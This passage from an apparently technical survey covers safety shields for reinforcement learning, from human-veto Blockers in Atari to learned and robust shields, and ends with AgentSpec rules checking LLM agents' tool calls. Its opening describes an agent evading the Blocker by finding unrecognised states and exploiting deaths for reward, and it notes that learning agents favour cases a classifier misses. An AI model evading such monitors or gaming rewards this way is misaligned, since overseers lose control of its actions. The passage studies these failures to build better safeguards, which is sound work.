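If the agent dies at the right moment in the game, it repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of exploiting this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, running along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The Blocker did not detect the danger, presumably because this position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

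The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used for training and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. The retrained Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

This failure shows why an error rate measured on past data gives weaker assurance than the emulator's exact prediction, even though a person may recognise dangers beyond any search depth. A classifier that misses 2.5 per cent of catastrophic actions would still catch all 120 in a test about one time in twenty, because 0.975¹²⁰ is about 0.05. The test is also informative only if later actions resemble the ones in it. A learning agent changes its behaviour, and if it earns reward from a catastrophe, it will favour the cases the classifier misses.

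### The cost of human labels

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend with a simple formula:

time = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted one catastrophe in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. That makes 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds of the person's time, or about 4.4 hours.

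The total was this low only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes constantly. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would have taken about 110 days of nonstop work. A more careful agent therefore takes longer to oversee, because the person spends nearly all the time reviewing safe actions.

Dangers that the agent reaches late in the game have the same effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. The researchers estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to watch all those frames. At Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years.

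Designers can save some of this time by placing the agent near the danger. In Space Invaders, the agent learned to stay to the left of the first barrier, where it could not shoot any of the barriers. Waiting for it to try the other barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours of labelling, so the researchers started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right. They also proposed calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar state. But the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is much the same problem as building a perfect Blocker.

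Human vetoes also require an environment slow enough for a person to react. A game can run at reduced speed, unlike a physical system such as the diving F-16.

Later work on robots has made more use of each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several such methods. RLIF gives the agent a negative reward whenever a person steps in, so the person's correction does not have to be especially good. HIL-SERL stores the corrections as examples the agent learns from. In both, a person generally still has to watch the robot and decide when to intervene.

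In *UniIntervene++*, a second learned agent decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control. It keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, whereas Saunders and colleagues' Blocker stayed fixed once the person had left. Continued learning could help when the robot's behaviour changes, but the second agent can also make mistakes, so the design still lets a person take over.

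## Grid worlds with hidden state, noisy sensors and several agents

Most of the shields described so far have access to the system's exact state. The 2017 shield for Seaquest, for example, read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A robot with a short-range camera or a noisy position sensor does not have this access. Researchers usually model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation z instead of the state s. O(z|s) is the probability of observing z in state s.

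### Actions that are safe in every possible state

A grid world has three cells in a row, with a wall to the left of cell 1 and a pit in cell 3. A robot is in cell 1 or cell 2, which look the same to its sensors, and it can move left or right.

Moving left is safe in both cells, because the robot either goes from cell 2 to cell 1 or bumps into the wall and stays in cell 1. Moving right is safe only in cell 1, because from cell 2 it leads into the pit. The shield therefore permits only moving left. It blocks moving right even when the robot is in cell 1, because the observations so far do not rule out cell 2.

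Moving left also removes the uncertainty, since the agent ends in cell 1 from either start. The shield can then permit a move right into cell 2.

To do this, the shield keeps track of the belief support B, the set of states that fit everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation z, the new set is

B' = { s' : T(s, a, s') > 0 for some s in B, and O(z|s') > 0 }

In the example, B goes from {1, 2} to {1} and then to {2}. As in the backward computation for the drone, only what is possible counts, not how likely it is.

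If a second pit replaces the wall, each cell still has a safe move (right from cell 1, left from cell 2), but no move is safe in both. The set {1, 2} is dangerous, although either cell would be safe if the robot's position were known. The shield has to stop the robot before its position can become this uncertain. Its safe set must therefore consist of belief supports instead of single states, and n states have 2ⁿ − 1 of these, or 1,023 for 10 states and over a million for 20.

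### Learning with sparse rewards

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined such shields with deep reinforcement learning. They computed the shields with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Computing a shield takes exponential time in the worst case, but each of theirs took at most a few minutes.

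Their specifications name states to avoid and states to reach. The designers must supply the possible transitions but no probabilities or rewards. If the agent only has to avoid some states, the model may include transitions that never occur, as any conformant model may. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the transitions must be exact, because the only route to the goal in the model might depend on one that does not exist. As with other shields that only keep a goal achievable, the agent must still reach it by exploring, with no guaranteed time limit.

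The researchers used six grid tasks, most of which rewarded the agent only at the end. In Obstacle, the agent must find the exit of a maze with traps and can observe only whether it is on a trap or at the exit. An agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. A shielded learner therefore received the reward from the start and learned much faster.

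The shield helped little in Evade, where the agent must reach a door without being caught by a faster robot. An agent acting at random reached the door in about 1 per cent of attempts without the shield and 8 per cent with it. The shield rarely restricted the agent, which could usually choose an equally good action or scan the grid to find the robot.

Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the belief support (the set of states the agent might be in) as an extra input. This sped up learning in some tasks, but agents without a shield still broke the rules, because the belief support doesn't show what the next action could lead to.

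### Switching the shield off

In a further test, the researchers removed the shield after 1,000 training episodes, either at once or gradually. In the gradual version, the shield's probability of acting fell from 1 to 0. The table shows violations for the learning algorithm REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
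|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

The gradual method worked far better than removing the shield all at once, as in the spacecraft-docking and Snake experiments. The agent experienced the consequences of some unsafe actions while the shield still prevented most of them. But five violations contradict the claim in Carr and colleagues' abstract that agents "remain safe" after shielded training. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield where it is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical.

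### Building the shield in parts

The number of belief supports limits how large a task one shield can cover. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the task into regions and compute a smaller shield for each.

Dividing a 4 × 4 grid into four quadrants reduces the number of belief supports from 65,535 for all 16 cells to 1,020. Each quadrant has 255 belief supports, because it includes its own four cells and the four neighbouring cells that the robot could enter in one move.

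Each sub-shield treats the cells just outside its region as the end of its task. If the robot might be in either of two regions, both sub-shields list their safe actions, and the robot may take only actions on both lists. The researchers prove that these actions never lead to a forbidden state, provided that the regions cover the whole grid and every possible starting state. The theorem does not guarantee that the lists share an action. With a pit on each side, as in the example above, two sub-shields that each covered one cell could permit opposite moves.

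The table compares the largest versions of four tasks that each method solved within 100,000 seconds.

| Task | One shield | Sub-shields |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 257 states | 401 states |
| Refuel | 1,201 states | 4,609 states |
| Evade | 10,368 states | More than 16,391 states |
| Intercept | 9,690 states | 49,235 states |

The abstract claims an improvement of two orders of magnitude, but the largest gain is about fivefold where both sizes are known. For the biggest version of Evade, the central method timed out before it could count the states, so the gain there is unknown.

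Agents with sub-shields never broke the rules. They succeeded in 75 per cent of runs during learning, compared with 90 per cent for agents with a single shield, and both reached 95 per cent afterwards. The researchers chose the regions by hand. Each region was a quadrant of the grid or, in tasks with an opponent, a combination of the agent's quadrant and the opponent's.

### Weighing actions by how safe they seem

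A shield based on belief supports becomes useless if the sensors can never rule out danger. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the sensors' probabilities instead. Their shield permits every action that might be safe but changes how often the agent takes it:

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe|s, a) / P_π(safe|s)

P(safe|s, a) is the estimated probability that action a is safe, and P_π(safe|s) is its average under the agent's policy. The shield computes both from a short logic program whose facts and rules have probabilities. If every action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, the formula becomes ordinary masking.

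Yang gives a driving example in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023). The sensors report an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, on the left with 0.2 and on the right with 0.5. The rules give a crash probability of 0.9 for accelerating into an obstacle and 0.4 for turning into one. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

| Action | Original policy | Probability of being safe | Shielded policy |
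|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Turn right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

The estimated probability of a crash falls from 0.41 to 0.24. A shield that accepted no risk would permit only braking and doing nothing.

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original. Let p be the probability that an action is safe. The average of p is E[p] under the original policy and E[p²]/E[p] under the shielded policy. The difference is the variance of p divided by E[p], which cannot be negative.

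This guarantee is much weaker than those of the earlier shields, because the agent may still take an action that will probably cause a crash. It also applies to the shield's estimates, which depend on the sensors. Suppose the sensors in the example are wrong and the only obstacle is on the left. The true crash risk is then 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 under the original policy but 0.16 × 0.4 ≈ 0.06 under the shielded one. The proof that learning converges to the best policy also assumes perfect safety information.

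The researchers tested the method on a star-collecting game with stationary fires, a version of Pac-Man and a car race, using sensors that were more than 99 per cent accurate. They also penalised the agent in training for low estimated safety. On average, their agent committed 51 per cent fewer violations than an unshielded agent and 25 per cent fewer than an agent with a conventional shield, which had to round each sensor reading to 0 or 1. It also received slightly more reward than either of them.

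Perfect sensors barely changed this result. Violations were 50 per cent lower than without a shield, so many of the remaining ones must have had other causes. One is that the shield looked only one step ahead. In Pac-Man, looking three steps ahead lowered the normalised violation score from 0.82 to 0.57 but raised the time per evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. Looking four steps ahead took 27 seconds. In the car race, the sensors did not capture the car's inertia, and the conventional shield caused 18 per cent more violations than no shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) says that writing several future steps into the logic program may be cumbersome, and extends the method to options, which are behaviours that last several steps.

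### Actions that are unsafe only together

With several agents, the safety of one agent's action can depend on what the others do at the same time. Suppose a blue robot is in cell 2 of a corridor and an orange robot is in cell 4. Each can move left, stay or move right. They collide only if both enter cell 3, so eight of the nine joint actions are safe.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) uses a central shield that checks the agents' joint action and, if it is unsafe, changes the actions of as few agents as possible. In the corridor, the shield would stop one robot and let the other go.

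The computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and four have 625. On their four grid maps, the researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two agents.

They therefore also built "factored" shields, each of which covers a small block of the map and whichever agents are in it. An agent can cross into another block only if both shields allow the move, and otherwise it stays where it is. With four agents, these shields prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other, although they earned more reward than the shielded agents in the second. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that agents get stuck at the borders between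 blocks because neighbouring shields do not share information and so reject safe moves.

### Shields without communication

Both designs require the agents to communicate with a shield before every move. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) remove this requirement in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by splitting a central shield into one shield per agent. Every combination of individually permitted actions must be safe, and each agent must be able to work out the shield's next internal state from its own observations alone.

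Their algorithm starts from one safe joint action and tries to add individual actions one at a time. It keeps an addition only if every new combination is safe and every agent can still tell what the next shield state is. In the corridor, it might start with both robots staying and then permit the blue robot to move left or right. The orange robot could then stay or move right but not left, because the blue robot might enter cell 3. This leaves six of the eight safe joint actions, and the other two would require the robots to coordinate. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to recover some of this freedom by letting the agents learn which of several pre-checked sets of local rules to follow.

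On the grid maps, the decentralised shield permitted nearly as many joint actions as the central one, averaging 22.07 of 25 compared with 23.30. Neither allowed a collision, and neither consistently led to higher rewards. In a harder task, two particles had momentum but could observe only their relative positions. Starting from random positions, unshielded agents broke the rules about 116 times in 100 test episodes, while agents with either shield never did. Unlike the agents' memoryless policies, the shields could infer the particles' speed from successive positions.

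Decentralising the shield took less than 30 seconds, but the designers must first compute the central shield, and that computation is still exponential. The method also assumes that all agents can derive the same safety-relevant information from what they observe. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, address cases where they cannot.

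Any error in the central shield's model passes to the individual shields. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones, even for these small grids. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they propose learning the shields instead, for cooperating agents that observe the full state but have neither a model nor a written safety specification.

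## Shields built from samples when the dynamics are unknown

Designers who can't write a model of the environment can try to learn one from data. But an agent usually gets that data by exploring, and a shield needs the model to keep exploration safe, so the first data has to be collected without a reliable shield. In the Atari experiments with human vetoes, a person stood in for the shield while this first data was collected. The methods in this section start from a simulator, recorded data or the agent's own unprotected exploration, and their guarantees depend heavily on which they use.

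### How much data one action needs

Suppose designers want to know how often a robot falls when it takes a certain action in a certain state. They try the action n times and count the falls. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the observed frequency lies with probability at least 1 − α within

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

of the true probability. For 99 per cent confidence, α is 0.01, and 1,000 attempts give a margin of 0.051. If the robot fell 50 times, its true risk could be anything from 0 to about 0.10. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 26,500 attempts.

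Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary when events are rare. If the true risk were p, the probability of n attempts without a fall would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, this drops below 0.01 at n = 459, so after 459 attempts without a fall, the designers can be 99 per cent confident that the risk is below 0.01. If the robot falls once, they need about 660 attempts in total for the same confidence.

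Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which apply this kind of exact calculation to both ends of the range. Each end gets half of the permitted error, so the required number of attempts without a fall rises from 459 to 528.

All of a shield's intervals must be right at once. One of the researchers' test tasks is a grid of 15 × 15 cells with five actions, which makes 1,125 state-action pairs. If each pair had one interval that was right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all were right would be about 1 in 80,000. Designers therefore use the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. For 95 per cent confidence overall, they divide the remaining 5 per cent probability of error among all the intervals.

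If they don't know which moves are possible, they need an interval for every combination of cell, action and next cell, or 253,125 in the grid. The probability that any given interval is wrong can then be at most 0.0000002. To show that an unobserved transition has a probability below 0.01, they need about 1,600 samples instead of 528. The increase is modest because the number of samples depends on the logarithm of the permitted error. But they need that many for each of the 1,125 pairs of cell and action, which makes 1.8 million in total.

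### Shielding against the worst model

The intervals describe a robust MDP, which is an MDP with a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action instead of a single distribution. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues treat it as a game. The agent chooses an action, and an adversary then chooses the most dangerous probabilities that the intervals allow. The lowest risk the agent can be sure of achieving from state s is

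β(s) = min over actions a of [ max over allowed probabilities μ of the sum over s' of μ(s') · β(s') ]

with β = 1 for failed states.

Suppose an action can lead to a crash, to a ledge where the risk is 0.2, or to safe ground. In the data, the robot never crashed, and it reached the ledge in 15 per cent of cases and safe ground in 85 per cent, so the estimated risk is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. Suppose the probability intervals are 0 to 0.01 for the crash, 0.1 to 0.2 for the ledge and 0.7 to 0.9 for safe ground. The adversary picks the highest probabilities for the crash and the ledge, which leaves 0.79 for safe ground, so the worst-case risk is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.05.

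The shield then works like the risk-budget shield in the drone section, except that the expected budget must not exceed the current budget under the worst allowed probabilities. With a budget of 0.04, a shield using the observed frequencies could permit the example action, but the robust shield would reject it.

If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that follows the shield's rules keeps the probability of failure within the limit from the first training step. The intervals have a confidence level of 95 per cent, so up to one data set in twenty could produce a shield without a valid guarantee, and the designers could not tell which.

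The researchers also prove that the best return available under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy as more data narrows the intervals. Their bound doesn't give a useful estimate of how quickly this happens. For undiscounted returns, their general formula for one constant in the bound gives a value above 10³⁶⁰ in the 225-cell grid, where the smallest slip probability is 0.025.

### Transitions that never appear in the data

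Designers can't prove from samples alone that a transition is impossible, because it might just be very rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. If designers already know which transitions are possible, they need to learn only the probabilities. Otherwise, they can assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, such as 0.01. Once the lower bounds on the observed transitions' probabilities add up to more than 0.99, any other transition would have a probability below 0.01, so the shield can rule it out.

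The designers supply both assumptions because the data cannot confirm either. These assumptions are weaker than a full model, but they serve the same purpose as the conformant model in earlier sections.

### How return recovers with more samples

The researchers built shields for two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man game, using 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. For comparison, they built one shield from the true probabilities and another from the observed frequencies alone. They trained the agents with PPO, using three random seeds.

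With few samples, the robust approach sometimes produced no shield. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit. With more samples, a shield existed but was very restrictive, so the agent stayed well within the limit and got a lower return. As the intervals narrowed, the return rose towards that of the agent whose shield used the true probabilities. The shield based on observed frequencies often allowed high returns, but with small and moderate samples the agent frequently violated the limit.

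These experiments are better evidence about return than about safety. The researchers tested safety in only 15 episodes per seed. The strictest limit was a failure probability of 0.01. An agent with a true risk of 0.05 would still get through 45 episodes without a failure one time in ten. Four of the six tasks allowed the agent to fail in half of all runs.

The first data came from a simulator, which the researchers could start in any state, including one next to a bomb. They needed to sample only the parts of the state that matter for safety. In Pac-Man, coins on 28 cells can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways for each combination of player and ghost positions, but the shield's states leave out the coins, and there are 4,624 of them.

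A physical robot can't be started in every state, so its designers would have to use records of earlier operation. If these contain no example of some action in some state, the probability intervals for that action run from 0 to 1, and the worst case may be certain failure. The shield would then let the agent take the action with a probability no larger than the remaining budget, so the agent would rarely collect the data needed to show that the action was safe.

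### Imagined futures in a neural model

Counting transitions works only if the agent returns to the same states many times, and an agent that sees through a camera may never receive the same image twice. In such cases, researchers use a world model, a neural network that compresses observations into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how it will change after each action. The shield can run this model forward before the agent acts, much as the Atari shield ran the emulator.

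In 2021, Peter He and colleagues proposed latent shielding for environments whose dynamics are unknown. Approximate model-based shielding, which Goodall and Belardinelli introduced in 2023, gives the learned world model an extra output to predict safety violations. The shield overrides the agent if too many of the futures the model simulates contain a violation.

Hoeffding's inequality also applies to imagined futures, but it only bounds the error in estimating the probability of a violation in the world model. With 1,000 imagined futures, the shield can estimate that probability to within 0.051 at 99 per cent confidence. The real probability may be far from this estimate, and imagining more futures wouldn't bring the two closer. A guarantee therefore needs a separate assumption that the world model is accurate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shields with learned dynamics generally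 have no guarantee based on a finite number of samples.

### RECREG

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines several of these approaches. It trains two policies at once: a task policy to maximise reward, and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule.

At step t, the shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and following the backup policy from then on. If this risk is below a threshold ε_t, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup policy acts. The thresholds must sum to at most ε, the risk limit for the whole run. For a limit of 0.05 and a run of 100 steps, equal thresholds would be 0.0005 each. The limit on the sum is meant to keep the risks from adding up as they did in the drone demonstration.

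Goodall and Belardinelli state that the total risk stays within ε if the backup policy's own risk at the start is also below ε. That condition seems too weak. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the thresholds are 0.05 for each of the first two steps and 0 afterwards. The shield rejects the first proposal, and the backup's action fails with probability 0.09, after which the backup could avoid all further risk. The shield may then permit a second action with a risk of 0.04, which brings the total to 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04 = 0.126, above ε. The total stays within the sum of the thresholds plus the backup's initial risk, so the ε bound holds if the backup starts with no risk.

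RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield obtains its risk estimates:

- In the exact mode, designers supply the transition probabilities, and the guarantee applies from the start of training.
- In the model-based mode, the shield estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and uses them to calculate the risk over the next H steps.
- In the model-free mode, it learns the H-step risk directly from experience, without estimating transition probabilities.

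The last two modes need a horizon H long enough to reveal every excessive risk. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a submarine that fails to surface and runs out of oxygen within a known time. Designers who don't know a suitable horizon can lengthen H until the agent meets the safety limit, but they may learn only from violations that H was too short.

The model-based guarantee holds with high probability once the agent has visited every state-action pair on the order of

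(H/ε')² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

times, where ε' is the permitted error in the risk estimate, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted probability of error. For the 225-cell grid with five actions, take H = 20, ε' = 0.0005 and δ = 0.05. The formula gives about 3.6 trillion visits per pair, before any constant factor. No agent will complete that many, so in practice the evidence for this mode has to come from experiments.

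The model-free mode's guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training. In both learned modes, the agent collects the first data by exploring while the shield's estimates are still poor.

RECREG's software also gives each rejected action a value of 0, so the task policy learns to stop proposing it. This works because rewards are never negative, a condition the convergence proof requires. If ordinary actions could have negative values, a rejected action might look like the best choice.

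Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on a set of small tasks, including grid worlds and Pac-Man, with ten seeds each. RECREG met the safety limit in almost all of them, and the exceptions were mostly tasks with more states. The main results cover only the last 100 training episodes, by which time the shield had learned from earlier mistakes.

They also compared the exact mode with a risk-budget shield on four tasks where both knew the true probabilities. RECREG earned more on all four. In media streaming, for example, it scored −21.4 against −26.0, although its measured safety of 0.951 was slightly below the required 0.96. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to the budgets the other agent had to choose, which become more numerous as the number of actions and next states grows.

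For image-based tasks, RECREG uses the world model DreamerV3. The shield repeatedly simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy in this model and averages the predicted violations. In Seaquest, one rule required the agent to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. Another required it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Over five seeds, RECREG earned more reward than approximate model-based shielding under both rules and kept the violation rate low. Playing well mostly means following the first rule, so an agent with no safety mechanism also had few violations under it, which makes the 30-step rule the better test.

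### Dyna-SAuR

A learned model is most dangerous in regions where it had little training data, because it still makes predictions there. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, a method that trains a filter to avoid both failures and these regions.

Their model consists of seven neural networks that predict the next state. Where the training data are plentiful, the networks tend to agree, and where data are lacking, they tend to differ. The method trusts the model only where this disagreement is small. It then repeats the following steps:

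1. It trains the seven networks on all the data so far.
2. It trains a filter entirely inside the model. The filter earns 1 for each step in which the system stays safe and the model is reliable. Leaving that region costs 100 and ends the run.
3. It trains the task policy with the filter in place, using both imagined and real experience.
4. It adds 40,000 real interactions to the data, which usually enlarges the region where the networks agree.

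The filter is a form of projection. In each state, it divides the possible actions with a straight cut and blocks one side. A separate policy chooses the cut by outputting a vector of length less than 1. The vector's direction sets the cut's direction, and its length determines how much the filter blocks. Eisele and colleagues found this compact description essential because the method could not learn a reliable filter that still allowed high returns with an earlier description, which set the cut's slope and offset directly.

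The Dyna-SAuR experiments used two simulated tasks, with ten seeds each. In the first, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a target near the end of its track. In the second, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six controls had to move forward without falling or jumping too high. On the cart, Dyna-SAuR caused at most one failure per seed and earned more reward than the other safe-learning methods. On the walker, it earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained-learning method. In both tasks, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the comparison methods.

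But those counts leave out the initial data. Eisele and colleagues started Dyna-SAuR with 30,000 interactions for the cart and 4 million for the walker, all collected without safety constraints. For the walker, that is as much data as a hundred later rounds of training. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the other methods the same number of uncounted interactions. The result therefore shows that Dyna-SAuR can extend what it has learned with few further failures, but not that a walking robot could learn this way without many falls at the start.

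The data came from a simple balancing controller for the cart and a partly trained agent for the walker, both with added randomness. Designers could use existing records instead, but these would have to include a wide range of actions, because the model must be accurate for every action the filter permits.

Dyna-SAuR has not been proven safe in the real environment. Eisele and colleagues checked the model's accuracy on two slices of the cart's state space, over five rounds. Every prediction in the trusted region was within 0.01 of the true next state, and the model was accurate across a considerably larger region than the trusted one. They reported no similar check for the walker, where the trusted region also grew less.

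### FAITH

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, do without a model of the dynamics. Their designers specify a harm function h(s), which is positive when the system breaks the safety rule and larger for worse violations. A neural network then learns Q(s, a), the lowest peak harm the system can still achieve after taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a' of Q(s', a') }

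This is the worst-case value from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with the sign reversed and no disturbance. It is learned from experience instead of computed on a grid. A backup policy learns to choose the a' that gives the minimum.

A second network serves as the filter. It adds a correction to the proposed action and learns to minimise

(size of the correction)² + λ · max{ 0, Q(s, corrected action) + δ }

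where δ is a safety margin and λ is large. If the proposed action has a low enough Q, the best correction is zero. If a correction can make the action safe, the filter looks for a small one. If no action is safe, the λ term dominates and the filter chooses an action that keeps the predicted harm low. Most of the earlier shields need a separate fallback for this last case.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it with a humanoid robot that has 29 joints and must keep every part of its body out of an area representing a person. The robot recovers its balance after a light push and falls away from the person after a strong one. The fall does not count as a violation because the rule protects the person.

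The humanoid test used 4,096 simulated runs per task. When the robot only had to walk, 99.95 per cent of runs were safe, all but about two, and it earned 97 per cent of the return of an unfiltered robot. When it was also pushed, 85.5 per cent of runs were safe, compared with 84.5 per cent for the best version of a simpler barrier-function filter. That difference could be due to chance, and the robot earned a much higher return with the simpler filter, 115.5 against 80.0.

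FAITH also had no violations in a simulated driving task. In a task with a point moving along a line, it had none from starting positions where safety was possible, and its return was −220.6, close to the optimal controller's −219.4. But reducing λ to a quarter of its normal maximum cut the share of safe runs from 100 to 0.01 per cent. Omitting the backup policy's practice runs cut it from 100 to 84 per cent. Nothing in the method signals that the filter is invalid, so a designer would have to discover such problems by testing.

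All of these figures describe trained agents. Zhang and colleagues do not report violations during training, although the method needs some because Q learns where harm begins from stored examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe behaviour. Those violations do no harm in a simulator. They also ran the policy on a real Unitree G1 robot, with boxes in place of a person, but report no success rates. They use the theorem of Oh and colleagues to prove that a perfect filter would preserve the best safe return, but state that the learned filter has no such guarantee.

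### One slippery tile

Some claims about these methods are certain within a model, others hold with high probability if the sampling meets stated conditions, and the rest are supported only by measurements.

| Method | First data | Kind of claim | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECREG, exact | None; designers supply probabilities | Certain within the model | The probabilities are right |
| Robust shield | Simulator, sampled in every state | High probability | The simulator is right, and designers know the possible transitions or their minimum probability |
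| RECREG, model-based | Agent's own exploration | High probability | Enough visits to every pair and a long enough horizon |
| RECREG, model-free | Agent's own exploration | Measured only; proof for endless training | A long enough horizon |
| World-model shields | Agent's own exploration | Measured only | The world model is accurate |
| Dyna-SAuR | Unprotected interactions | Measured only | The model is accurate where its networks agree |
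| FAITH | Simulator, including violations | Measured only | The learned Q and filter are accurate |

All of these shields can fail if a single transition is missing from the data. For example, a robot turning on the one slippery tile beside a ledge might slide over the edge with probability 0.001.

If the designers left the slide out of the model, the shield in RECREG's exact mode permits the turn every time. The proof remains correct for that model, but it doesn't cover the real floor, where the tile is slippery.

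For the robust shield, suppose the designers assumed that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If they sample the turn 1,700 times in an accurate simulator, there is a nearly one-in-five chance that they see no slide, and their assumption then lets the shield rule it out. An agent that turns on the tile 20 times per run will fall with a probability of about 0.02, twice a limit of 0.01. If they had listed the slide as possible, the intervals would have allowed for it even with none in the sample. A simulator without the slippery tile would never produce a slide, however many samples they took.

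RECREG's model-based mode estimates the turn's risk as zero until the robot first falls. If that fall comes after 1,000 turns, the estimate rises to 0.001. With a threshold of 0.0005, the shield therefore blocks the turn only after that fall. A world model trained on the same experience would also have no basis for predicting a slide before then.

Dyna-SAuR's seven networks would all learn from the same data, which contains no slide. They would probably all predict that the turn is harmless, and the method would treat their agreement as a sign that the model is reliable there. FAITH's Q would have no example of harm to learn from, so its filter would leave the turn unchanged. If the shortest route to the goal crosses the tile, an agent that learns well will take that route repeatedly.

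## Language-model agents: rules enforced on tool calls

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, carries out tasks by making tool calls, which are requests to run a command, open a web page or use other software. The model writes these calls as text, so the set of possible actions is open-ended. Nobody has a transition model of everything a command could do to the computers, websites and databases an agent might reach.

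Developers can place a check between a tool call and its execution. The check compares the call with a set of rules, then allows, blocks or replaces it.

### A rule for deleting files

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing such rules. A rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, a condition and an enforcement step. A rule for file-deleting commands, built from the parts they list, looks like this:

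```
rule @inspect_deletion
trigger PythonREPL
check is_destructive_cmd
enforce user_inspection
end
```

PythonREPL is the tool the agent uses to run Python code. The condition, is_destructive_cmd, is a short function that returns true if the code contains a destructive command such as rm, which deletes files.

Suppose a user asks the agent to free some disk space. A run might go like this:

1. The agent proposes code that lists the largest files. This activates the rule, but the condition is false, so the code runs.
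2. The agent proposes code that uses rm on a folder of old recordings. The condition is true, so AgentSpec holds the code back and asks the user.
3. If the user agrees, the code runs. If not, AgentSpec ends the task.

The other three enforcement options are to end the task without asking the user, to execute a substitute action such as moving the folder to the recycle bin, and to tell the model about the violation and have it plan something else. Executing a substitute action is equivalent to a failsafe controller replacing the agent's action.

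The rule applies to every call that meets its condition, whatever led the model to propose it. But it protects only against commands that its condition covers.

### Tests on code, household and driving agents

To test the rules on code, Wang and colleagues used a benchmark of 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them. In two categories, its code never contained the flaw the instruction asked for. In the other 23, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 per cent. The researchers, acting as the user, then let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless.

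The test provides no evidence about deletion rules, because the agent ran no code for any of the 30 instructions in the category "Delete sensitive files".

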